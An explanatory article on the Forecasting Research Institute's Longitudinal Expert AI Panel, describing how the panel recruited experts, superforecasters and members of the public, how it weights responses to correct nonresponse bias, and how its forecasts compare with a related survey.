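# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: how it was built and what repeated surveys of the same forecasters can show

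## What the panel is and why it was set up

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of the same people about the future of artificial intelligence. Its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are. Roughly once a month, FRI sends the panelists five or six questions, most of them about outcomes that anyone can check later, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use in 2030. The 339 experts who answered at least once in the first three rounds were computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. FRI puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the US public.

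FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), released on 10 November 2025, presents the first results and describes the method at length. Connacher Murphy and Josh Rosenberg work at FRI. Their coauthors include Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and FRI's chief scientist, whose research on forecasting tournaments gave rise to the term "superforecaster". Academics from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and several other universities are also coauthors.

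The donor Craig Falls and the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy fund the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create it, and lists the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

The project grew out of a complaint that people on both sides of the public debate about AI rarely commit to forecasts that could turn out to be false. Heads of AI companies predict cures for all diseases and the disappearance of whole classes of jobs, while skeptics expect a modest gain in productivity at best. Murphy and colleagues wanted forecasts that could be checked, and the reasons for them, from the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Once outcomes are known, FRI can see which panelists were accurate and what those panelists expect on questions that are still open. Because the same people keep answering, it can also see who has changed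 their mind.

### One survey, several surveys or a panel

Suppose a research team asks 100 AI experts in 2025 whether AI will pass some milestone by 2030, and 40 say yes. A one-off survey like this shows only what those experts thought in 2025.

A year later the team draws a fresh sample of 100 experts, and 50 say yes. Experts may have changed their minds, or the second sample may have happened to include more optimists. Larger samples make such a chance difference less likely, but they do not help if the type of person who agrees to answer has changed.

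Now suppose the team had gone back to the original 100 people, as in a panel survey, and again found 50 saying yes. A change in who was asked could no longer explain the rise. The team could also see how many people had changed their answers, which it could not learn from two separate samples. Ten people might have switched to yes while everyone else answered as before. Or 30 might have switched to yes while 20 switched away from it, which would produce the same total but mean that the experts' views were far less settled.

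Panels have two problems that fresh samples don't have. Members drop out over time (attrition), and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Answering the same survey for years may also change how people think about the subject, which survey researchers call panel conditioning.

### The earlier surveys

Researchers had been polling AI experts for more than a decade before LEAP. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published an influential survey in 2014, whose main aim was to find out how widely opinions ranged. Katja Grace and colleagues moved closer to forecasting in 2016, when they asked machine-learning researchers about specific milestones in AI progress. They ran similar surveys in 2022 and 2023. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about modified versions of many of the 2016 milestones.

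These surveys mostly used new samples and slightly different wording each time, so a difference between the 2016 and 2023 results may reflect different respondents or questions rather than experts changing their minds. In a partial exception, Zhang's team, and Grace's in 2022, matched some of their respondents to their own 2016 answers. Murphy and colleagues know of no other repeated sample of AI experts and describe LEAP as the first continuous panel of this kind.

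Changing views are one of five problems that Murphy and colleagues set out to address. Another is who gets surveyed. Most earlier surveys recruited authors from leading AI conferences, which included people who build AI systems but left out most people who study their economic effects or advise governments. The experts who reply can also differ from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom found that researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more worried about the technology's negative effects. In the 2016 survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and both traits were associated with expecting human-level machine intelligence sooner. Earlier teams often collected such details but did not use them to correct their results. LEAP recruits from four expert communities and reweights the answers.

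Vague questions cause a different problem. Forecasters who read a question differently can all claim afterwards to have been right, and nobody can score their forecasts. Some recent surveys don't aim to produce forecasts that can be scored. The Pew Research Center, for example, has asked for opinions on AI's impact over the next twenty years without defining an outcome to measure. FRI writes resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what the outcome was, before it collects forecasts, and shows them to the panelists. Even so, many people misunderstood a question about AI use in school lessons, so Murphy and colleagues dropped it from their analysis of the first three rounds.

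Earlier surveys typically asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, so their forecasts can't be checked in time to help an official who must decide now whom to trust. FRI asks about both near and distant dates, the earliest at the end of 2025, so that it can test whether people who do well on the near questions hold distinctive views about the distant ones. It had already collected short-run and long-run forecasts together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The approach depends on the assumption that skill at predicting next year's test scores carries over to predicting the economy of 2040. That may not be true, and the evidence will take years to arrive.

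The last weakness is that experts may not answer carefully or honestly. Forecasting is tiring, and long questionnaires drive busy experts away. Even a careful respondent may use an answer to express a hope or sound an alarm. Most earlier surveys that paid participants paid them the same however accurate their forecasts were. FRI adds prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work by Karger and others that found forecasts were more accurate when rewarded this way.

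### Answering one survey

FRI calls each round a wave and usually gives it a theme. The questions come from academic papers, policy reports, prediction websites, an academic advisory board and the panelists themselves. They cover what goes into AI (investment, electricity, talent), what AI systems can do, how widely people use them and how AI affects society. Some questions describe whole scenarios for AI.

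The second wave, in August and September 2025, was about science. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a panelist who opened it found five questions:

- the probability that AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 and 2040
- the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that will be "AI-engaged" in 2030
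- the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI, in 2027, 2030 and 2040
- the share of US electricity that will go to training and running AI systems, in the same three years
- the percentage of LEAP's own experts who will agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on a list is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems

Each question comes with background material, resolution criteria and, where available, past figures as a starting point. For the question about science papers, for example, the 2022 share was about 3%. Panelists enter their forecasts on an interactive page that displays the historical data.

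Panelists answer some questions with a single number per date. For others, they give quantile forecasts, which are the values they think the outcome will fall below with 25%, 50% and 75% probability. The drug question required quantile forecasts for three years, so answering it took nine numbers.

After giving their numbers, panelists write an explanation, which FRI calls a rationale. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words in the first three waves. Superforecasters wrote more, with 47% of their rationales running past 100 words, compared with 25% for experts. The panel wrote 1.7 million words in those three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Human judges and language models score the rationales, and FRI gives prizes for the best. It keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their rationales to them.

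The rationales also show how forecasters interpreted the questions. On the drug question, most people with high forecasts read "AI-discovered" broadly, while people with low forecasts tended to doubt whether narrow tools would count, and one asked about Bayesian methods and random forests, which are older statistical techniques. Part of the apparent disagreement about medicine was therefore about the definition of "AI-discovered", which readers could not have learned from the forecasts alone.

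FRI tells experts to expect a survey of 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Each survey has five or six questions, so experts spent roughly seven to nine minutes on each, including the rationale, and superforecasters about twice as long. The true figures are probably higher, because the timer stops whenever a panelist leaves the survey page, even to look something up. By comparison, Pew aims for ten to fifteen minutes per survey in its American Trends Panel, a large standing panel of US adults. Time spent is only a rough sign of care, however, and nine minutes is not long to produce nine numbers and an explanation.

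Pay does not explain the differences in effort. Experts receive $166.67 for each survey they complete, while superforecasters receive half that, $83.33, and spend about twice as long on it. Members of the public receive $8. In Wave 2, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part, so participation payments for the wave came to about $59,000, before any prizes. Twelve such waves a year for two years would cost around $1.4 million, more than the whole of Open Philanthropy's grant. The expense of keeping several hundred experts on hand is one reason most surveys of them have been run only once or years apart.

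### The waves so far

Ten waves had closed by 7 July 2026.

| Wave | Open for answers | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to August 2025 | General AI progress |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | AI for science |
| 3 | Closed by 10 November 2025 | Adoption and social impact |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5, 6 and 7 | Between Waves 4 and 8 | Economic effects, robotics, and security and geopolitics, one wave each |
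| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI timelines and long-term impact |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks from AI |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits of AI |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the dates for Wave 4, and FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives those for Wave 9. Wave 10 has its own post, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Wave 5 was published on 23 February 2026, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruited its superforecasters.

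Turnout is harder to follow than timing because FRI's summary posts on Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 do not give totals. Murphy and colleagues report how much each group shrank between Waves 2 and 3, which implies that about 263 experts, 56 superforecasters and 983 members of the public took part in Wave 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, so at least that many took part in Wave 8.

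FRI describes LEAP as monthly and expects it to run twelve surveys in a typical year, but the pace has been slower. From Wave 2 to Wave 10, a new wave opened every 38 days on average, or nine or ten times a year. At that rate, LEAP would run about 29 surveys in three years instead of 36. Most of the delay came early, when Waves 2, 3 and 4 opened an average of 47 days apart. Waves 8, 9 and 10 opened about four weeks apart, so by mid-2026 the panel was running at the intended pace.

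The interval between two askings of the same question matters more for measuring change, and it is much longer than a month. Each wave consists mostly of new questions on a new theme. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating old questions in the second year, but the first repeat came slightly early, in Wave 8, about nine months after the question was first asked.

A wave also stays open for three or four weeks, so the facts can change while people are answering. One question in Wave 8 used a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The benchmark rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a human expert. Panelists forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the wave opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before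 the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at three hours and six minutes. Panelists who answered in those last three days could have known that the record had doubled, and FRI's medians combine their forecasts with forecasts made in April.

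## Who was invited and who agreed to take part

AI experts are not licensed, so FRI had to decide who counted as one before recruiting. Murphy and colleagues chose the prominent people whom policymakers, business leaders and nonprofit leaders would be most inclined to consult about AI's progress and effects. People qualify through their standing in the field and do not need a record of accurate predictions.

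FRI's four groups of computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers leave out many people who know something about AI's effects. Hospital managers, union officials and schoolteachers may have seen firsthand how AI changed a workplace, but none of FRI's recruitment routes reaches them. Legal scholars and philosophers could join mainly by working at a think tank or through a colleague's recommendation.

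### Turning the definition into a list of names

FRI next built a sampling frame (a list of the people it could invite) for each group, starting from public databases and rankings.

To find computer scientists, FRI searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers and their citations, for papers on AI and computer vision published since 2012 with at least 30 citations. It put the 200 authors with the most citations on the list. People who have been publishing for longer have had more time to accumulate citations, so FRI separately ranked authors whose first paper had appeared within the past 12 years. It scored each of these authors by dividing each paper's citations by the paper's age and adding up the results, then took the top 100. A two-year-old paper with 200 citations therefore counted as much as a ten-year-old paper with 1,000.

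To find more young researchers, FRI also used reviewers' scores for papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. For each paper, FRI multiplied each reviewer's rating by that reviewer's stated confidence in it, added up the products and divided the sum by N^0.9, where N is the number of reviews. Dividing by N would have given a plain average, but N^0.9 slightly favors papers with more reviews, so a paper with four reviews scores about 3% higher than an equally well-rated paper with three. FRI then invited the first author of each top paper, or the next author if it could not find contact details. It took 40 authors from the newest conferences (ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024), 20 from the year before and ten from each earlier conference back to 2021.

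FRI began its search for economists in RePEc, a database of economics publications. It looked for papers on technological change that mentioned AI in the title, keywords or abstract, ranked their authors by citations per year, and took everyone in the top 300 with public contact details. A broader search on innovation and economic growth added the top 57 authors, rather than the intended 50, because of a clerical error. Because these lists went further down the rankings than those for other groups, FRI kept only people who had at least 400 citations or worked at one of the top 50 economics institutions, which left 323. It then added 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from all fields whom the University of Chicago's Clark Center polls on policy questions.

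Employees of AI companies are harder to rank individually, so FRI chose companies from two rankings of AI developers and then looked for people inside them. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, ranks developers by training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model. Chatbot Arena, a website, ranks them by users' votes on which of two models gave the better answer. From each ranking, FRI wanted ten people at each of the top five developers and six at each of the next ten, preferably core contributors to the latest models. That would have made 220 people, but FRI found 209 because some companies publish few names.

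FRI also used Crunchbase, a database of company finances, to pick the 30 AI-related private companies that had raised the most money, each at least $500 million. The list includes Databricks, Waymo and Anduril, so "industry" covers people who apply AI to cars and weapons as well as people who build chatbots. FRI wanted to draw 550 engineers and research staff at random from these companies but could identify only 370, because Crunchbase had no contact information for ten of the companies.

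To find policy researchers, FRI combined two published lists of think tanks that work on AI, one from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and one from a 2020 index compiled at the University of Pennsylvania. It counted separate AI programs within the same institution as separate think tanks, for a total of 62, and picked five research staff at random from each. It also invited researchers at Epoch AI.

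The word "prominent" therefore fits some panelists better than others. FRI selected computer scientists and economists largely for their own records. In industry and policy, it selected well-known institutions and often chose at random which of their employees to invite. A government office may well ask an institution like Brookings for advice about AI, but a randomly chosen member of its research staff is unlikely to be someone the office would ask for by name.

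FRI also drew names from two sources that covered more than one group. The first was *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, which contained 173 different names. FRI assigned each person to one of the four groups and left out those who fit none. The second was recommendations from the people it had invited. Each could name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and then add more if they wished.

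Asking experts to recommend likely opponents as well as likely allies is a sensible precaution, because experts who recommend only their friends can fill a panel with one school of thought. The referrals led to 172 more invitations. To stay on the panel, a recommended person had to qualify through another recruitment route or have more than 1,000 academic citations (more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). Only seven of those who enrolled failed this test. Murphy and colleagues do not report how many of the recommended people who joined were likely allies and how many were likely opponents, so it is hard to know whether the precaution worked.

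### How many accepted

The first round of invitations did not bring in enough people, so FRI invited more in every group. It added computer scientists from further down the citation rankings and the top eight AI professors at each of ten leading universities. It invited speakers and listed attendees from events on the economics of AI, held in the United States or online since 2022 by organizations such as the National Bureau of Economic Research, OpenAI and the regional Federal Reserve banks. It sought up to 50 more people at each of the best-funded AI companies. At think tanks where at most a tenth of the invited staff had responded, it approached another 20.

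These additions more than doubled the sampling frame, from 1,773 names to 4,013. Murphy and colleagues give the counts for each group, which can be used to calculate the response rates.

| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Response rate | Published panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
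| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

About one in 14 invited experts took part. FRI nearly tripled its list of industry employees but still got fewer participants from industry than from any other group. Confidentiality rules and demanding jobs may have kept people away, but we can't tell from the counts alone. Policy researchers were about three times as likely to accept, perhaps because commenting on the future of AI is already part of their work. With such a low response rate, the panel could be heavily biased, though the rate alone doesn't prove that it is. FRI later reweighted the responses to reduce any bias.

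The table gives two totals for the experts, 280 and 339. Murphy and colleagues describe both as the number of people who completed at least one survey, and they don't explain the difference. FRI moved some people between groups when they enrolled, but this can't explain the difference because it leaves the total unchanged. For example, a highly cited academic who had since joined an AI company became an industry expert.

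The smaller figure may leave out people who joined through referrals. In that case, 59 of the 172 people recommended would have taken part, or about a third, which is believable for invitations that began with a colleague's suggestion. The smaller figure could also be older. If all 339 belong in the calculation, the overall response rate rises to 8.4%, which is still low.

The larger total also conflicts with other reported figures. According to Murphy and colleagues, 277 experts completed the second wave, 23% fewer than the first. The first wave must then have had about 360 experts, more than the 339 reported to have completed any of the first three. Calculations of who joined and who left can therefore only be approximate, though an error of this size would hardly change a median forecast.

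The response rates for individual groups are even less certain, because the paper gives conflicting signals about whether participants are counted by their original groups or their new ones.

### The experts on the panel

The 76 computer scientists in the published panel are well established, but most are far from the top of the citation rankings with which FRI began. Forty-one are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. Twenty-three of the 76 wrote top-rated papers at NeurIPS or ICLR. Only ten come from the list of the 200 most-cited authors, though others from that list may be in the industry group. The median computer scientist on the panel has 7,100 citations, compared with about 138,000 for the authors FRI first found through its citation search.

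Twenty of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other leading developers or heavily funded AI companies, or contributed to a top language model. The remaining 35 joined the group by other routes, including referrals and the searches for highly cited computer scientists. Citation data exist for 59% of the industry experts, and their median is 9,100 citations, higher than for the computer scientists. Many of the industry experts are therefore published researchers. People who sell AI products or manage their introduction in other businesses are unlikely to have joined the panel through the main routes.

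Economists are the smallest and most academic group, with 54 professors among 68 members. The policy group is the largest, with 119 members, 75 of whom work at 17 organizations. These include Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as institutes with opposing views on regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Abundance Institute. Twelve *TIME* honorees are spread across the four groups.

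In the first three waves, the groups of experts did not differ sharply in their forecasts, as they would have if, say, economists expected little from AI and company employees expected a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the groups in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where about 20 would be expected by chance. Groups of around 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences reliably, but the result makes it less likely that the panel's medians depend heavily on how many experts of each type FRI recruited.

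### Superforecasters and the public

FRI invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 took part. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Good Judgment chose the others from its public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite research by Barbara Mellers and others showing that such forecasters stayed unusually accurate over several years of tournaments, so their results were not just luck.

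The panel includes superforecasters for their skill in forecasting, and they need not know much about AI beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how one of them, Dan Mayland, considered what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland, who is also a coauthor of the LEAP paper, checked the definition of a driverless vehicle and whether it might change. He then checked that the starting figure, 0.27% at the end of 2024, was calculated the same way as the eventual answer would be.

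Mayland concluded from the growth of Waymo, the largest operator, that the share might double each year. Starting from 0.27%, three doublings give 2.2%, his central forecast for 2027, and six give 17.3%, his forecast for 2030. Finally, he imagined that he had been wrong and considered what might have caused the error, such as an accident followed by stricter rules. The median expert expected a higher share in 2027, 7.3%. Mayland suspected that he gave more weight than the experts to regulation and the practical difficulty of expanding from city to city.

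FRI first invited about 2,600 members of the public who had taken part in its earlier studies through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to answer surveys. It chose people who had stayed engaged in demanding projects lasting several weeks. It later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, because too few had joined. In all, about 1,400 people took part, roughly half of those invited.

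Choosing people who had already completed long forecasting surveys probably gave FRI more careful answers and fewer dropouts. It also produced an unusual sample of Americans. FRI can adjust for age, income and party, but not for willingness to spend half an hour a month writing about the future of AI, because it has no national figures on that.

### What panelists earn

An expert who completes twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, and a superforecaster who does the same earns $1,000. Members of the public earn $8 per survey, which FRI based on the usual pay for CloudResearch participants.

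At the median completion times, experts earn about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56, yet 90% of the invited superforecasters accepted, compared with about 7% of the experts. Superforecasters enjoy forecasting enough to have entered tournaments in their own time, and they already had a connection with the company that recruited them. A senior researcher at an AI company is unlikely to decide whether to take part based on $2,000 a year.

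### Whether prominent people are good forecasters

One objection to FRI's definition is that being well known in a field does not make someone good at predicting it. Citations reflect past work, and the topics in FRI's search included medical imaging, earthquake warnings and the use of machine learning to find mineral deposits. An author could rank highly for work on any of these without having thought much about where AI is heading. Many of LEAP's questions also go beyond any one discipline. Someone who knows how to train a language model may have no special insight into how quickly offices will adopt it or how fast power stations can be built.

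Murphy and colleagues have good reason to choose prominent people, because governments will consult such people whether or not they forecast well. It is therefore useful to know what they expect, how much they disagree and whether they are changing their minds. Surveying unknown forecasters, however skilled, would not reveal this. Selecting people by citation counts and company rankings also lets other researchers check the choices. If FRI had relied on its own judgment of who was wise about AI, critics could reasonably have suspected it of picking people whose views it shared.

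The case is weaker if readers take the panel's median as the best available prediction. Evidence of accuracy then matters more than standing, and little exists so far. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks, subject experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to AI advances that later happened, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

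This suggests that knowledge of a field can help, and that an excellent forecasting record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI. But the comparison covers only events that occurred, so it would also make a group look accurate if it gave high probabilities to everything. It also doesn't distinguish famous experts from obscure ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute can eventually use LEAP to test the objection more directly. It already plans to compare the accuracy of different groups of experts. It also knows how the panel's computer scientists and economists rank by citations, so as questions resolve it can check whether the highly cited ones forecast more accurately than their colleagues. If citations turn out to be unrelated to accuracy, the panel will still show what influential people believe, but policymakers will have a reason to consult different people.

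### The panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute mentions no new recruits or replacements in its posts on the waves held from April to June 2026. But the people whom policymakers would consult change over time. FRI took its Chatbot Arena rankings from November 2024, its *TIME* honorees from 2023 and 2024, and one of its two lists of think tanks from 2020. A researcher who became influential in 2026 would not appear in any of them. By the end of three years, the panel could be a better guide to how the prominent experts of 2025 had changed their views than to what prominent experts think in 2028. FRI could recruit newcomers to keep the panel current, but it would then have to report their answers separately from those of the original members, because a change in the combined median might come from the newcomers.

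## Correcting for who answered

Only about one in 14 invited experts took part, so FRI needed to know whether they resembled those who didn't. In most respects they did. Murphy and colleagues compared the first wave's respondents with the original invitation list and found nearly the same proportions of men (78% and 77%) and of people with postgraduate degrees (77% and 75%). The respondents were three years younger on average, and slightly more of them lived in North America.

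The respondents differed from the invitees much more in their affiliations. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement that aims to direct resources toward improving the world, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. FRI defined these labs as the ten developers of the 20 models trained with the most computation.

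FRI's test for ties to Effective Altruism was deliberately broad. People qualified if they or their employer had ever had funding ties to the movement, if they had publicly endorsed it, or if they called themselves affiliated or "adjacent". Anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks also qualified, whatever they thought of the movement. The test may exaggerate the gap a little, because FRI could ask only the people who enrolled how they described themselves, not those who ignored the invitation.

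An imbalance like this distorts a survey only if the overrepresented people answer differently from everyone else. The distortion is called nonresponse bias. Suppose people tied to Effective Altruism give some event a 40% chance on average and everyone else gives it 20%. With 28% of the sample affiliated, the overall average is 25.6%. With 15% affiliated, it would be 23%.

### Raking by hand

FRI corrects for these differences by raking, the most common way to weight opinion polls. Everyone starts with a weight of one. The analyst takes one characteristic and multiplies people's weights so that the sample matches the known total, then does the same for the next characteristic. Each adjustment can disturb the earlier ones, so the analyst repeats the whole sequence until the shares stop changing.

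A sample of 100 respondents with LEAP's imbalances would include 28 people with ties to Effective Altruism and eight who work at top labs. In this example, four people belong to both groups, a number invented for illustration. FRI's targets are 15% for Effective Altruism affiliation, slightly above the 14% that Murphy and colleagues report elsewhere, and 18% for lab staff.

To lower the affiliated share from 28% to 15%, the analyst multiplies the weights of affiliated people by 15/28, or about 0.54, and everyone else's by 85/72, or about 1.18. This corrects affiliation but lowers the lab share from 8% to 6.9%, because half of the lab staff were affiliated and their weights fell.

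The analyst next multiplies the weights of lab staff by 18/6.9, or about 2.62, and everyone else's by 82/93.1, or about 0.88. This corrects the lab share, but it also more than doubles the weights of the four affiliated lab employees, which raises the affiliated share back to 16.9%. The analyst therefore has to adjust for affiliation again and then for lab staff, after which both shares are almost exactly right.

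| | Respondents | After adjusting affiliation | After adjusting lab staff | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated, top lab | 4 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Affiliated, elsewhere | 24 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Not affiliated, top lab | 4 | 4.7 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Not affiliated, elsewhere | 68 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Total affiliated | 28% | 15% | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| Total at top labs | 8% | 6.9% | 18% | 18% |

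Each lab employee without ties to Effective Altruism now counts as 3.2 people, while each person with those ties outside the labs counts as 0.42. Weighting a few people this heavily makes the results less precise. By a standard approximation (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights), these 100 respondents provide about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones.

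An analyst could avoid repeated adjustments by matching every combination of characteristics at once, but the categories of FRI's eight characteristics form 6,144 combinations, nearly all of which would be empty in a panel of 339 experts. Raking requires only the totals for each characteristic.

### The targets

| Characteristic | Target |
|---|---|
| Experience in the field | 43% have up to 10 years, 24% have 11–15, 13% have 16–20 and 20% have more |
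| Age | 16% are under 30, 56% are 30–44, 23% are 45–64 and 5% are older |
| Effective Altruism | Affiliated: 15% |
| Gender | Male: 78%; female: 20%; non-binary or self-described: 2% |
| Continent | North America: 60%; Europe: 23%; Asia: 14%; other: 3% |
| Education | Postgraduate degree: 75% |
| Expert group | Computer science, economics, industry and policy: 25% each |
| Top AI lab | Employed at one: 18% |

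FRI took these targets from its initial sampling frame, except for the equal shares for the expert groups. People FRI added when it widened its search, and people recommended by colleagues, receive weights if they answer, but they were not counted in setting the targets. The weights therefore bring the panel's makeup closer to that of the experts FRI first set out to survey.

FRI chose to give each expert group 25% of the total weight. Industry employees made up 36% of invitees but 20% of respondents, while policy researchers made up 16% of invitees and 34% of respondents. Equal shares cut the average policy researcher's weight by about a quarter and raise the average industry employee's by the same proportion. Nobody knows what share of the world's AI experts are economists, and we can't infer it from the invitation list, because FRI decided how many people to invite from each field. Equal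 shares are a reasonable solution, and they stop the group most willing to respond from dominating the results.

FRI does not weight responses by citation count. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. Murphy and colleagues consider these figures similar, though the respondents' average is about a fifth lower.

Even after weighting, the sample did not match every target. In Wave 1, people tied to Effective Altruism ended up with 12% of the weight, a slight overcorrection by FRI, and lab staff with 16%. Weighting raised the share with postgraduate degrees from 77% to 79%, further from the target of 75%.

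Murphy and colleagues do not explain these misses, but they could have several ordinary causes. If the analyst stops adjusting before the shares settle, only the last characteristic adjusted is sure to match. Many analysts also cap the largest weights so that no single person counts for too much, and a cap would make it hard for a few lab employees to represent 18% of the panel. FRI may also have calculated the weights for a wider group than the people who answered Wave 1.

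### How much the weights changed

To see whether weighting mattered, Murphy and colleagues calculated the median forecast for each question with and without the weights. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts to compare questions measured in dollars with those measured in percentages. In each of the first three waves, the median shift for experts was zero. The largest shift was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations, on a question in the science wave. If the forecasts on that question had followed a bell curve, the weights would have moved the median to the 35th percentile of the unweighted forecasts.

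We would expect small shifts, because cutting the affiliated share from 28% to 15% moves an average by 13% of the gap between affiliated people and everyone else. Even a gap of 20 percentage points would change the result by only 2.6 points.

The test can also easily produce a shift of zero. Forecasters like round numbers, and when many give the same answer, the median may not move even if the weights change a good deal. Extreme answers also make shifts look smaller because they inflate the standard deviation. On a question about jobs, FRI capped forecasts at an increase of 4,000 percentage points, and a few answers near that cap would make almost any change in the median look tiny.

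Corrections for different characteristics may also cancel out. FRI reduced the influence of people tied to Effective Altruism and increased that of lab staff. If both groups expected unusually fast progress, the first correction would lower the median and the second would raise it. The overall shift could then be close to zero even though both characteristics were strongly related to people's forecasts. Applying each correction separately would show whether this happened.

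FRI weights the public's responses by age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and political party to match the US population. These weights never moved a median by more than 0.21 standard deviations. FRI does not weight the superforecasters' responses. Nearly all of the superforecasters invited took part, so there was little nonresponse to correct.

In the launch paper, Murphy and colleagues report weighted medians but compare groups using unweighted Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether members of one group tend to give higher answers than members of another. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. The p-value for that difference is below 0.001, but it was calculated from the unweighted samples. A gap this large would probably still be significant with weighting,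 but some borderline differences between the expert groups might not be.

### What weighting cannot fix

Raking relies on the assumption that people who answered would forecast much like people with the same recorded characteristics who did not. This assumption is especially doubtful for lab staff, because the employees who expect dramatic progress may be less likely to answer if they are also the busiest and the most worried about confidentiality.

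Suppose 100 lab employees receive invitations and ten accept. Those ten give some milestone a 30% chance on average, while the 90 who declined would have said 60%, so the true average for lab staff is 57%. Everyone outside the labs says 20%. If lab staff are 8% of the sample, the overall average is 20.8%. Weighting them up to their correct share of 18% raises it to 21.8%, but the correct average is 26.7%. Weighting closes only about a sixth of the gap because it gives the ten volunteers more influence without adding the views of the 90 who declined. If the volunteers had been more skeptical than the rest of the panel, weighting would have moved the average in the wrong direction.

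According to Murphy and colleagues, several panelists skip certain questions because they have inside information. That is proper, but the people who know most about a question may be missing from its results, and none of the eight characteristics would reveal their absence.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may not capture all the variation in opinion. FRI could find out more by offering a random sample of the people who declined good pay to answer two or three questions. Even a few dozen replies from lab staff would be more informative than adjusting the weights further.

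### A similar survey with different answers

A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, provides a rough outside check. It asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect the US economy. The check is not fully independent, because several of the researchers also work on LEAP and the two surveys recruited from many of the same kinds of sources.

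Of the 4,866 experts contacted between October 2025 and February 2026, 147 completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. Removing those who did not meet the study's criteria left 69 economists, 27 industry professionals and 25 policy researchers. The study also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

FRI then gave LEAP a shortened version of the survey from 9 February to 2 March 2026. 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public responded. Respondents to both surveys estimated the probability of a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The median probabilities were quite different.

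| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| Industry and policy experts | 15% | 23% |
| All experts | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 19% | 20% |

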